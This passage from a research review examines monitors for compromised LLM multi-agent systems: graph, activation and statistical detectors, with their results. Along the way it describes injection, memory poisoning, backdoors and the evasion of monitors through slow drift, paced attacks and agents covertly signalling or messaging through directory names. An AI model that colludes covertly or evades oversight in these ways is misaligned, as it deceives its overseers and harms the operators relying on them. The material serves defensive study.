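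The case studies show that one kind of graph can describe two different systems, and that a monitor can use it to explain an alarm by giving the attack's route. He and colleagues made the traces themselves and worked out the attack paths from the same systems. They report individual detections but no recall or false-positive rate, so the case studies don't measure how often the monitor is right.

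### G-Safeguard

A detector can also learn from examples which agents are suspicious, so that nobody has to write a library. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, do this with a graph neural network, a model that scores each node using information from its neighbours. At the end of each round of messages, their system works as follows:

1. A text-embedding model turns everything an agent has written into a vector, which becomes the agent's node. It does the same for the messages along each edge.
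2. The network updates each agent's vector with the vectors of the agents that sent it messages.
3. After several updates, a classifier converts each vector into a probability that the agent is under attack.
4. The system cuts the outgoing edges of every flagged agent, so its messages no longer reach the others in the next round.

The second step has the general form:

hᵢ(new) = combine(hᵢ, aggregate over senders j of ψ(hⱼ, eⱼᵢ))

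Here hᵢ is the vector of agent i, eⱼᵢ represents the messages from j to i, and ψ is a learned function of the two. After one update, an agent's vector contains information about its direct senders, and after two, it also contains information about their senders. So the checker's score can rise because of what the reader wrote, even if the checker's own text looks harmless.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on groups of GPT-4o-mini agents in which they had planted attackers, so they knew which agents were compromised. Some attackers had instructions to spread wrong answers to quiz questions, others passed on malicious tool results, and others had false statements in their memory. They then tested the guard on five models and on groups connected as chains, trees, stars and random graphs.

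Their main measure is the share of agents that behave maliciously or give a wrong answer. With DeepSeek-V3 agents arranged in a star, this share rose from 25% before the discussion to 74% after three rounds without the guard, but only to 29% with it. A network trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger groups. Among 65 agents, it reduced the share after three rounds from 51% to 12%.

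In one series of tests, attackers passed malicious tool results to Claude 3.5 Haiku agents. A larger share of agents misbehaved with the guard than without it in all four kinds of group, for example 25% instead of 17% in the star. The guard may have cut off honest agents whose replies would have helped the others.

Detection accuracy was mostly above 75% in the memory tests. This is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, because a detector that never flags anyone is also 75% accurate when two of eight agents are attackers. Wang and colleagues concede that the guard acts only after some agents have been compromised. Cutting edges also can't retract what those agents have already sent, so the reader's note would remain in memory.

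### A graph-based successor

G-Safeguard's success didn't carry over to other kinds of attack. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning*, trained it on tool attacks using the original method and tested it on five other sets of runs. In three of them, agents had behaved unsafely or followed injected instructions during a task. In the other two, the attackers were planted agents. The table gives AUROCs for the version trained on tool attacks, for one retrained on each kind of run, and for the team's own detector, FGLGuard.

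| Test runs | G-Safeguard, trained on tool attacks | G-Safeguard, retrained | FGLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe behaviour in tool use | 0.512 | 0.695 | 0.726 |
| R-Judge, recorded agent runs | 0.630 | 0.810 | 0.895 |
| AgentDojo, prompt injection | 0.605 | 0.676 | 0.680 |
| Planted attackers, quiz questions | 0.331 | 0.835 | 0.883 |
| Planted attackers, false documents | 0.287 | 0.922 | 0.944 |

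The original version did worse than guessing on the planted attackers. Retraining the same network raised its AUROC from 0.287 to 0.922 in the last row, so the problem was the training data, not the design. BlindGuard and XG-Guard learn only from normal runs, so they don't need attack examples, but both scored slightly below 0.5 on Agent-SafetyBench.

FGLGuard is the strongest detector in this comparison, which does not cover the defences *INFA-Guard* (2026), *PropGuard* (2026) or *SAIGuard* (2026). It keeps most of G-Safeguard's design but gives a vector even to agents with no incoming messages. It also lets several operators train a detector together without sharing their traces. Each operator trains a copy on its own runs and sends only the model changes to a central server, which averages them. With four operators doing different kinds of work, the resulting detector came within 0.03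 AUROC of one trained on all their data in one place.

At run time, FGLGuard gives each agent the higher of its own score and the highest score among its direct senders. Suppose the reader writes to the checker, the checker writes to the payer, and they score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, with a threshold of 0.5. The checker's final score becomes 0.7, but the payer's rises only to 0.3 because the reader doesn't write to it directly. If the guard checks only payments, it lets this one through. The guard also builds its graph from only the last few rounds, three in the experiments, so it can't connect a payment with a note from a month earlier.

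The results on the first three sets are less impressive than those on planted attackers. If the scores of safe and unsafe runs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.726 would catch about a third of unsafe runs at a false-positive rate of 10%. On R-Judge, FGLGuard's 0.895 is below the 0.940 that Hu and Wang got from the length of the records alone, though the two teams may have split the data differently. The R-Judge and AgentDojo runs also provide little evidence about how a compromise spreads between agents, because Yu and colleagues converted these records into simple chains.

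The labels are another weakness. On Agent-SafetyBench, a safety model labeled each run as safe or unsafe, and its labels agreed only moderately with GPT-5's. Yu and colleagues then gave every agent in an unsafe run the same label. The detector can learn to recognize unsafe runs from these labels, but it has no examples of which agent started the compromise. In live tests on AgentDojo, where a program checks whether an attack worked, FGLGuard reduced the attack success rate by 43%, so more than half of the attacks that would have worked still did.

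### Activations instead of a graph

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, dispense with the graph and examine what happens inside each agent's model. Their method, AcMAS, takes the activations (internal numerical values) of the model's last layer at the last word or word fragment an agent writes. It scales this vector h to length 1 and compares it with a centre μ, the average of such vectors from harmless runs:

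distance = 1 − (h / |h|) · μ

AcMAS flags an agent if the distance is above 0.12. The method doesn't need to know who wrote to whom, and it doesn't need agents to take turns. G-Safeguard assumes fixed rounds, but in many real systems agents start work whenever a task arrives. Xu and colleagues tested both arrangements with five combinations of attack and task. The averages over these tests were:

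| Arrangement | Method | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounds | G-Safeguard | 80% | 23% | 0.92 |
| Fixed rounds | AcMAS | 94% | 5% | 0.99 |
| No fixed rounds | G-Safeguard | 51% | 48% | 0.65 |
| No fixed rounds | AcMAS | 93% | 6% | 0.98 |

Without fixed rounds, G-Safeguard flagged honest agents almost as often as attackers. With fixed rounds, it ranked agents quite well (AUROC 0.92), so a better threshold might have closed part of the gap. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a monitor that checks every agent at every step. If errors were independent, a team of four harmless agents would set off at least one alarm in about 19% of rounds.

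AcMAS may partly detect differences in agents' instructions rather than compromise. In the published example of memory poisoning, the attacking agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) differs from the others' and tells it to convince them of its answer. Mohsin and Rahman's collusion probe mostly detected such instructions. Xu and colleagues would need to give all the agents the same instructions to show that AcMAS also detects an agent that has merely accepted a false message.

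The centre also depends heavily on the kind of work the agents do. With a centre built from quiz questions, AcMAS flagged every harmless agent in tool-use tasks. Its false-positive rate was still 100% after the researchers mixed in 100 harmless tool-use traces, and fell to 16% after 200 and 7% after 300. They report that building a new centre from scratch takes only 50 to 100 traces. However, the operator first has to notice that the work has changed.

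An operator needs access to a model's activations to use AcMAS. Operators have that access when they run open-weight models on their own computers, but not when a provider runs the model and offers it only through an interface. Each model also needs its own centre, and Xu and colleagues didn't test teams that mix models. The check adds about 0.2% to the model's response time.

When AcMAS flags an agent, it moves the agent's activations towards the centre and has it answer again. In a test where five specialised agents answered HotPotQA questions together, cutting off flagged agents with G-Safeguard reduced the share of tasks that produced any answer from 96% to 68%. With AcMAS, the share stayed at 96%, and the answers were almost as accurate as without an attack.

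This correction probably works because the models learned many of the answers in training. In one example, a false memory gives J. R. R. Tolkien's birthplace as England, and the corrected agent names the right city. No model has learned a small supplier's bank account number in training, so the same correction couldn't restore the right number for the checker.

In the invoice system, AcMAS might flag the reader while it follows the injected line. It would be less likely to flag next month's payer, which reads an ordinary approval and handles it normally. *The Agent Knew* showed that activations can't reveal a fact missing from the context. AcMAS also judges each agent separately, so it could flag both the reader and the checker without showing that one had misled the other. An investigator would still need the messages to find the source.

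### How far a single disturbance spreads

*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) measures spread by running the same request twice. The researchers built a simulated finance system with seven specialist agents, including a risk assessor, a fraud checker and a customer-service agent. Both runs start from the same database. One run is clean, and in the other the researchers disturb part of the system, for example by lowering a risk rating or replacing an account number. They then compare the two runs agent by agent.

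For each agent, a formula measures how much the numbers, wording, names and verdict differ between the runs. Two language models also score the difference, and the average of the three scores is the agent's harm. Local harm is the sum over the agents that the attack targets, and global harm is the sum over all agents that took part. The measure of spread is:

amplification = global harm / local harm

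A value of 1 means that nothing changed outside the targets. Without a defence, the averages were:

| Disturbance | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 58% |
| Several colluding agents | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 69% |
| Shared context | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 71% |
| Delayed or stored in memory | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 60% |

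Among single agents, the risk assessor was the most damaging target, with an amplification of 4.62 and an attack success rate of 88%. Other agents treat its rating as evidence, much as the payer relies on the checker. An attack counts as successful if it takes effect, no defence blocks it and the system gives a proper answer, so the success rate doesn't measure how often a harmful transfer went through.

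Rahman and colleagues conclude that a single compromised agent produces the strongest amplification. The ratio of global to local harm doesn't establish this, because language models word their answers differently each time. Suppose there are five agents, each differs by 0.1 between two harmless runs, and an attack adds 0.1 to each target but doesn't affect the other agents. With one target, local harm is 0.2 and global harm is 0.6, so the amplification is 3. With three targets, the amplification is 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. These values are close to the pattern in the table, even though the attack hasn't spread between agents.

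The main results don't include a comparison between two clean runs, so they don't show how much of the 3.91 is ordinary variation. A separate score does show damage beyond the targets. It rates the quality of the whole run from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), and it rose from 0.06 to 0.18 with one disturbed agent and from 0.04 to 0.49 with delayed attacks.

The ratio can also mislead operators when they compare defences. In the test with a manipulated stock price, IntegrityGuard reduced the amplification ratio from 3.44 to 1.52, but only because local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36. Global harm stayed at 0.55. The guard also reduced attack success in this test from 44% to 6%, which is the better reason to use it.

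IntegrityGuard compares each agent's answer with its assigned task and the tool results it received. It blocks the answer if, for instance, the agent was asked about one account and reports on another. This reduced attack success from 71% to 5% for shared-context attacks and from 58% to 25% for single agents. It also blocked about a third of harmless requests in both groups of tests. IntegrityGuard checks one agent's work at a time, although Rahman and colleagues present it as a whole-trace defence. The attacks it stopped must therefore have left contradictions within single agents' records. In the invoice example, the checker's record contains no such contradiction because a note explains the mismatch.

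### Chains, meshes and shared memory

The way agents are connected affects how far a compromise can travel and how easily a monitor can follow it. Wang and colleagues' tests without a guard allow a direct comparison. These are the shares of agents that misbehaved or answered wrongly after three rounds:

| Model and attack | Chain | Tree | Star | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, wrong quiz answers | 55% | 63% | 74% | 76% |
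| GPT-4o-mini, wrong quiz answers | 46% | 45% | 49% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrong quiz answers | 50% | 43% | 57% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini, malicious tool results | 37% | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, malicious tool results | 16% | 13% | 7% | 3% |

More connections meant more spread in the first row, as is commonly expected, but less spread in the last row. An agent in a well-connected group receives messages from more attackers, but also from more honest agents that might correct it. Whether the attackers or the honest agents have more influence apparently depends on the model and the attack, so an operator can't assume that a chain is safer. These models are all older, and current ones may respond differently.

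Sudden errors are easier to trace when agents work in a chain. In the fixed sequence that He and colleagues describe, each agent passes its work to the next, so if the result suddenly goes wrong, the cause is probably the last agent to act or the one before it. Small errors can still build up unnoticed along the chain, so the researchers recommend checking intermediate results as well as the final one.

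With an orchestrator, the route between agents changes from run to run, so the monitor has to reconstruct it each time. Most messages pass through the orchestrator, which makes them easier to collect. But a bad decision by the orchestrator can reach every other agent even when each follows its instructions exactly. The monitor therefore has to judge the orchestrator's plan as well as the other agents' work.

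A compromise is much harder to trace in a mesh, where every agent can write to every other, than in a chain. A chain of eight agents has one route from the first to the last, while a mesh of eight has 1,957 routes between any two agents, counting only those that visit no agent twice. Message times and contents rule out most of these routes in a given run, but a long discussion in which everyone repeats the same claim can leave many possible sources.

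Shared memory can connect agents as densely as a mesh does. If 20 agents read and write the same store and the monitor treats it as a single node, the monitor can't rule out that any agent influenced any other. Giving each note its own node narrows the agents a note could have influenced to those that read it. Notes also remain after a run ends, so He and colleagues argue that a monitor has to follow changes in the store over many rounds.

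Rahman and colleagues found the highest attack success with corrupted shared context, though it beat collusion by only three of 150 attack requests. Agents that are otherwise working properly can agree on a wrong answer because they all read the same source, and their agreement then looks like independent confirmation. A monitor can check for this by tracing each agent's claim back to its source and counting the separate sources. If the risk, fraud and compliance agents all approve a transfer because of one note, their three approvals rest on a single piece of evidence.

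A tool can also become shared memory without anyone planning it. In OpenAI's July incident, the system was designed to keep about 1,200 agents apart, so a graph of permitted contacts would have had no edges between them. But the agents communicated through directory names in the package store. A monitor would have found these connections only if it had treated each new directory as a possible message and recorded which agents later read its name.

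## How can a monitor detect escalation over time?

The evidence of a growing compromise may be too weak on any one day to justify an alarm. A monitor can add up small deviations in the same direction across observations. It still has to raise the alarm early enough for someone to act, without raising false alarms over chance variation or a change in the agents' work.

### The cumulative sum

Suppose the operator of the invoice system counts how often the checker approves a payment despite a mismatch. A monitor converts each day's count into a score, x, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal days. An alarm that goes off when x exceeds a fixed limit of 3 would rarely go off by chance, but it would also rarely go off if the checker became slightly more lenient and the average score rose to 1.

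The cumulative sum rule, or cusum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the excess:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The sum starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when it passes a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k makes the sum fall after ordinary scores. The sum can't go below 0, so a long quiet period can't lower it enough to hide a later attack. The usual k is half the shift the operator wants to catch. For a shift of 1, k is 0.5, and a common choice for h is 5.

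In this series, the checker becomes more lenient on day 5:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

On day 7, for example, the sum is 1.0 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 2.4. The sum passes 5 on day 12, the eighth day of lenient behaviour, although no single score is above 1.9.

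The last zero also gives a rough date for the change, here between days 4 and 5, but that date can be wrong. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, works through an example in which the data shift at the eighth observation and the alarm comes at the twelfth, but the sum has been above zero since the second. An investigator who relied on the last zero would start reading six observations too early, which would take some extra time but wouldn't miss anything.

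The chapter also gives the average number of observations before an alarm, for charts that watch for shifts in both directions:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Fixed limit of 3 | Cusum, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Same cusum with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the cusum needs about a quarter as many observations as the fixed limit, and it raises false alarms slightly less often. The fixed limit detects large shifts a little faster, so operators often run both.

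With a head start, the sum begins at h/2 instead of 0. This suits an operator who has just cleaned up after an incident and isn't sure the repair worked. In OpenAI's July incident, agents set up a new message board about a day after the evaluations resumed.

An average of 465 observations between false alarms can still mean frequent false alarms. If 20 agents each have their own sum and one score a day, a false alarm occurs somewhere in the group about every 23 days. If the monitor scores every step of a busy agent, 465 steps may take less than a day. These figures assume that successive scores are independent, which is doubtful for an agent that carries the same context from step to step.

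The monitor can add up scores across agents before adding them up over time. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations in one agent's score takes 38 days to detect on average. If all 20 agents shift by that much and their noise is independent, the combined score shifts by 10/√20, or 2.2 standard deviations, and the cusum detects the shift in fewer than 4 days. With the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the combined score shifts by only 1.3 standard deviations, and detection takes between 4 and 10 days.

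The allowance that reduces false alarms also helps a patient attacker. A score of 3 raises the sum to 2.5, and five average days bring it back to zero, so an attacker who waits a week between steps starts from zero each time. The monitor could instead update the sum only when a new invoice arrives from the same supplier. Waiting would then no longer reset the sum, although a series of genuine invoices still could.

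### Scoring the stages of an attack

Another way to keep old evidence is to record which stages of an attack have already occurred. HOLMES, a system Milajerdi and colleagues presented in 2019, did this for break-ins on computer networks. It matched operating-system events to seven stages, from the first intrusion to the removal of traces, and connected events when information had flowed between them. It multiplied the severities of the stages, weighting later stages more heavily.

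In the invoice system, the stages might be an unverified claim entering shared memory, a check failing, and money going to a new account. Suppose each stage scores from 1 if nothing has happened to 10 if the evidence is severe, and the scores are multiplied. A suspicious note (3), an approval despite a mismatch (4), and a first payment to an unknown account (4) give 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. Nine suspicious notes with no later consequences give only 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. A cusum would score the nine notes higher than the sequence that ended in a payment.

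A genuine change of bank would look the same as fraud, as with a pooled score. Someone also has to define the stages in advance. HOLMES worked with events of fixed types, such as a program opening a file, whereas a monitor of agents first has to determine whether a sentence counts as an unverified claim.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of whether the order of steps adds information. Its monitor sorts unfinished runs into a few states and estimates the risk that a run in each state will fail within three steps. The researchers then added a rule to the monitor that an agent must read something between any two changes it makes. For runs in the same state, the estimated risk was 10% if the agent had complied, 16% if it had made a change and not yet read anything, and 31% if it had broken the rule. Adding the rule also helped the monitor rank risky moments,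 raising the area under its precision–recall curve from 0.457 to 0.510, where 1 is perfect. The gain is modest and comes from predicting failures in customer-service tasks, so it only indirectly supports scoring an attacker's progress.

### Early warning of a distributed backdoor

In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues measured how early a monitor can detect an actual distributed attack. In their testbed, a manager agent divides a task among three subagents that call tools. Some tools are poisoned and return the correct result with an encrypted piece of a program attached. The agents carry on working because the encrypted text means nothing to them. After the run, a program outside the system collects the pieces from the agents' memory, decrypts them and executes the result. It needs all four pieces, and no tool result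 contains more than one.

The user sees a normal answer, so checking whether the task succeeded doesn't reveal the attack. The researchers recorded the step at which each piece arrived and whether the program ran at the end. They used five open-weight models and two sets of tools, one for searching a company database and one for weather, news and geographic data. This produced 2,082 runs with an average of 14 steps:

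- 1,101 runs contained no fragment
- 553 contained fragments, but the attack failed
- 428 ended with a successful attack

The success rate depended on the combination of model and tools. With the smallest Qwen model, 84% of runs with fragments succeeded on the weather and news tools but only 19% on the database.

Their main detector is a conventional classifier built from many small decision trees. After each step, it computes statistics on the text so far, mainly how random the characters look, and estimates the probability of an attack. The researchers trained it on unfinished runs, tested it on runs it had not seen, and set its threshold to give a false-alarm rate of about 1% on runs without fragments. It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left.

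They also trained a version on complete runs only, which gives later warnings but fewer false alarms:

| Training and threshold | Attacks flagged | Median steps left | False alarms, no fragments | False alarms, failed attacks | False alarms, all safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished runs, 1% budget | 99.5% | 12 | 1.1% | about 80% | 27.6% |
| Complete runs, 0.5 | 99.1% | 5 | 0.4% | 30.7% | 10.5% |
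| Complete runs, 0.75 | 94.9% | 4 | 0.2% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| Complete runs, 0.9 | 86.0% | 3 | 0.2% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

The 80% follows from the other figures in its row. Fernandez Arias and colleagues count a run as safe unless the program was assembled and executed, so almost all the false alarms behind the 27.6% figure are runs where someone planted fragments but the attack failed. An operator would probably want to know about those runs too, since the tools were poisoned. The false-alarm rate is 1.1% when the detector is used to identify tampering and 27.6% when it is used to predict whether an attack will succeed, and it can hardly distinguish attacks that succeed from those that fail.

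Even at 1.1%, a company with 10,000 harmless runs a day would have about 110 false alarms.

The warning comes after the attack has begun. The detector flagged fewer than 1% of the detected attacks before the first fragment arrived, when it had nothing to detect. The operator has time to react only because the fragments are assembled after the run, at a point the operator can block. An attack that assembled them during the run could remove most of the twelve steps available to react. The study scored recorded runs, so it did not test whether an operator would have stopped the attacks in time.

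### How much did the earlier steps add?

Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested whether the detector caught the attack, which was spread over several agents, by combining the agents' records. As a control, they gave a second detector only the latest observation, with the same allowance for false alarms.

They also made the fragments less conspicuous. Encrypted text looks random, so they rewrote the fragments in the recorded runs as ordinary English words and retrained both detectors. They tested the detectors with and without information about length, because the rewritten fragments still made tool results longer.

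| Fragments | Length available to the detector | Latest observation only | Whole run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Yes | 100% | 99.3% |
| Encrypted | No | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary words | Yes | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| Ordinary words | No | 30.4% | 44.4% |

When the fragments were encrypted, one observation was almost always enough to detect an attack. With ordinary words, the detector that read only the current step did better than the one that also read earlier steps, as long as it could use length as a cue. Reading the earlier steps helped only when the detectors could use neither encryption nor length, and both then missed more than half of the attacks.

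The 14-point gain in the last row also varies with the tools. Reading the whole run helped with all five models on the database tools but hurt with four of the five on the other tools.

The main result is therefore better evidence that the detector can warn early than that it can combine evidence across agents. In the median attack, it raised an alarm at the first step, when at most one of the four fragments could have arrived and there was nothing to combine. It detected strange text being planted, which is easier than recognising that several harmless-looking pieces fit together. In terms of Hu and Wang's observability boundary, these individual records differed greatly from harmless ones.

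One clue did come from how the attack was distributed. Word-coded fragments in different places resembled one another because they reused words that are rare in ordinary tool results. In one classifier, this overlap became the most important feature after the researchers removed length, but it was too weak to carry over to the other set of tools.

Removing the cues also cut most of the warning time. For the version trained on complete runs, the median alarm on word-coded fragments moved from step 7 to step 12 when length was no longer available. It then flagged only 22.3% of the attacks before the fourth fragment arrived. The alarms still came before assembly, but only just. A language model trained on the raw text raised its first alarm much earlier, at a median of step 2. The researchers inserted the word-coded fragments into finished recordings, so the agents never read them, and live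 agents might react to them differently.

### Transfer to other tools

The feature detector worked well on new tasks with familiar tools but not on unfamiliar tools. The table gives F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and is 0 when a detector catches nothing, for encrypted fragments:

| Training and test data | Feature detector | Trained language model |
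|---|---|---|
| Same tools, new tasks | 0.891 | 0.849 |
| Trained on weather and news tools, tested on database | 0.000 | 0.531 |
| Trained on database, tested on weather and news tools | 0.647 | 0.639 |

The zero came from a misplaced threshold. In that test, the feature detector still had an AUROC of 0.864, so it usually gave attacks higher scores than safe runs, but the scores as a whole had moved and the old threshold no longer fit them. An operator might recover much of the performance by setting a new threshold on harmless runs with the new tools, as Mohsin and Rahman did when the wording of their agents' instructions changed. Fernandez Arias and colleagues don't report such a test. Without recalibration, the failure would be dangerous because the monitor would never raise an alarm, and the operator would have no sign that it was missing attacks.

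General-purpose safety monitors did badly throughout. One trained to recognise unsafe agent behaviour flagged 91.8% of all runs. Of two small language models asked to judge the runs, one passed nearly all of them and the other flagged most. The agents behave normally in this attack, so monitoring their behaviour reveals little. Detectors trained only on clean runs also failed, with AUROCs of at most 0.7. They averaged their measurements over the whole run, which diluted an anomaly present in only a few steps, and a longer history diluted it further.

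### Monitors that predict task failure

Two other projects check runs step by step before they finish, but they look for tasks that are going wrong. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to find the decisive error in a multi-agent run, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. After each step, their monitor either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the step and the agent responsible.

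The researchers trained a small model with seven billion parameters in two stages. First, they showed it pairs of unfinished runs that were identical except that one included the decisive error, and it learned to stop that run and let the other continue. Then they rewarded it for naming the step where the error occurred and the agent that made it. They made many of the examples by putting an error into a successful run, letting the agents continue from there, and keeping the run only if it then failed.

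On test runs from mathematics, programming and general assistance, the monitor identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful ones. The best commercial model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised a false alarm in 43.2% of successful ones. Training therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms. The monitor performed worst on general assistance tasks, which are probably closest to what a company's agents do.

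The evidence from an outside benchmark, Who&When, is less clear. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained monitor identified the right step in 57.7% of cases, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages fit 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42. If each model was scored only on the runs it flagged, as the different totals suggest, the trained monitor flagged fewer runs but found about the same number of errors.

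PrefixGuard, a monitor developed by Huang and colleagues, predicts whether a run will fail within a chosen number of steps. It sorts each step into one of 16 or 32 event types learned from past runs, and a small neural network updates the estimated risk after each event. In one failed run of 20 steps, it first raised an alarm at step 13. With its threshold set to give false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, it caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Older methods sometimes caught as many, but usually just before the run ended. A longer prediction window gave earlier warnings but did not reliably catch more failures. Huang and colleagues have not measured how well the monitor works on new tasks or new agents.

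Neither project tested attacks, and the labels both used would be misleading for many attacks. A run in which agents pay a poisoned invoice may be labeled a success, because every agent finishes its job and the supplier's invoice is marked as paid. A monitor trained on such labels would learn to classify the run as normal. The methods could still help detect compromises that disrupt the task, or help separate ordinary faults from attacks.

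PrefixGuard's check of written rules is more directly useful. Huang and colleagues tested 359 customer-service runs against five rules, one of which requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's own gift card. Of the 265 runs the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. In five of those 21, the tools accepted actions that the policy forbade. A similar rule about supplier accounts would catch the poisoned payment even if the batch counted as a success.

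### Monitors with and without memory

*Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) directly compares monitors with different amounts of memory. Two agents in a group of three, five or seven secretly tried to recognise each other in a public work channel, using remarks that could pass as ordinary discussion. Three kinds of monitor scored the same conversations. One saw a single message at a time, one kept notes as the conversation went on, and one read the full transcript afterwards.

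More information did not reliably improve detection. Keeping notes helped the monitors when Gemini 2.5 Pro agents were told how to signal, but not when these agents worked out their own way of signalling. In this harder test, the nine monitors had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.70 and caught 17% to 45% of the successful exchanges at a 5% false-positive rate on ordinary agents.

No monitor caught as many as half of the exchanges when the agents had no signalling instructions, even if it read the whole transcript. A Gemini monitor with the full text caught 22% of them, compared with 82% when the agents had instructions. For a Claude monitor, the figures were 38% and 78%. The test without instructions had only about 45 successful exchanges, so small differences between monitors mean little.

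Kaushik and colleagues then gave the monitors a description of the agents' strategies, drawn from other runs. Monitors that kept notes improved most consistently, perhaps because the description helped them select what to write down. The informed monitors still caught only 27% to 54% of the exchanges in the harder test. Xu's language models had also improved at detecting leaks after being told what to check.

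PrefixGuard's tests also suggest that keeping a running state does not always improve a monitor. Its network ranked risky moments better than a simpler model with no running state on two benchmarks, by 2.4 and 0.5 percentage points, and worse on the other two, by 2.4 and 1.8 points. An operator should therefore compare any monitor that reads a whole history with one that reads only the latest step, as Fernandez Arias and colleagues did.

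### Slow drift

A cusum needs a standard of normal behaviour, and normal work changes. Suppliers come and go, and a new model version may write shorter notes. Many operators would therefore let the monitor update its baseline b from recent scores:

b(t) = (1 − λ) × b(t−1) + λ × x(t)

With λ = 0.1, each new day's score makes up a tenth of the updated baseline. The monitor applies the cusum to the difference between today's score and yesterday's baseline. Updating the baseline prevents a lasting alarm after every harmless change, but it lets a slow enough attack become part of the baseline.

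Suppose the checker's average score rises by d every day. The baseline rises too, and the gap between them settles at d/λ. If the score rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day, the gap is 0.1 standard deviations, well below the allowance of 0.5, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After 200 days, the average score has risen by two standard deviations, and the monitor still treats the checker's behaviour as normal. With a fixed baseline and no random noise, the cusum would have raised an alarm on day 82.

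A fixed baseline would also raise an alarm after a harmless change, and if an operator resets it each time, gradual drift can go unnoticed again. One middle ground is to keep two baselines, one that follows recent work and one from a period that people have reviewed. Changing the second would require a person's approval. This catches drift only if the reviewed period was free of compromise. When the behavior of many agents shifts together, the monitor also has to consider the system as a whole, which system-wide control charts are designed to do.

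There is little evidence of how well any monitor detects escalating attacks in practice. Chu found no benchmark for the two slowest classes of attack, which include drift and attacks that build up across sessions, though newer work may have started to address this since Chu's search ended in April 2026. The missing benchmarks matter because attacks across sessions already exist. In one experiment that Chu cites, attackers who could only send an agent ordinary queries placed entries in its memory in 98.2% of attempts.

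### Dormant backdoors

Some compromises don't grow before they cause harm. An attacker who has tampered with a model's training data might make the model behave normally until a certain phrase or date appears. Until then, its records have the same distribution as those of a clean model, so a cusum has no shift to detect.

Once the trigger appears, the whole attack may take only one step, which the cusum can miss. If the payer makes a payment with a score of 5, the sum rises from 0 to only 4.5, below the alarm threshold. A fixed limit of 3 would raise an alarm at once, which is another reason to run both. But the alarm helps only if the system holds the payment until the monitor has scored it.

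A defender has a better chance of catching a dormant instruction in shared memory, because something had to write it there. The reader's trace records the creation of the poisoned note on the first day. A monitor could mark the note as unverified then and keep the mark until someone calls the supplier. A backdoor in the model's weights leaves no such entry in the agents' traces, so an operator has to look for it before deployment or limit what the agent can do in a single step.

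## How can an isolated deviation be told from a systemic one?

An alarm about one agent does not show whether other agents have changed too. If every agent reads the same poisoned note, quarantining one achieves little. A monitor can compare each agent with its own past behavior and with the other agents at the same moment, but either comparison can flag the wrong agents.

### Baseline, common change and residual

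A monitor can split any measured behaviour, such as the number of calls an agent makes to outside services in an hour, into three parts:

x(i, t) = b(i) + c(t) + r(i, t)

Here x(i, t) is what agent i does at time t, b(i) is that agent's baseline, c(t) is the change common to all agents at that time, and the residual r(i, t) is what remains of x(i, t) after subtracting b(i) and c(t). The monitor estimates b(i) from the agent's past records, subtracts it from the agent's current behaviour, and uses the median of these differences across all agents as c(t). The median is safer than the mean because one extreme agent hardly changes it.

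Suppose ten agents normally make 5 external calls an hour each.

| What happens | Common change | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| One agent rises to 15 | 0 | +10 for that agent, 0 for the others |
| All ten rise to 15 | +10 | 0 for all |
| Six rise to 15 | +10 | 0 for the six, −10 for the other four |

When only one agent's calls rise, that agent can be identified by its residual. If each agent's hourly calls follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, an agent reaches 15 by chance about once in 4,400 hours, so a group of ten would produce such a false alarm roughly every 18 days.

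When all ten rise, every residual is zero. A monitor that checks only residuals misses the event, so c(t) needs its own alarm. A monitor that compares each agent only with its own past would raise ten alarms without indicating that they probably have one cause.

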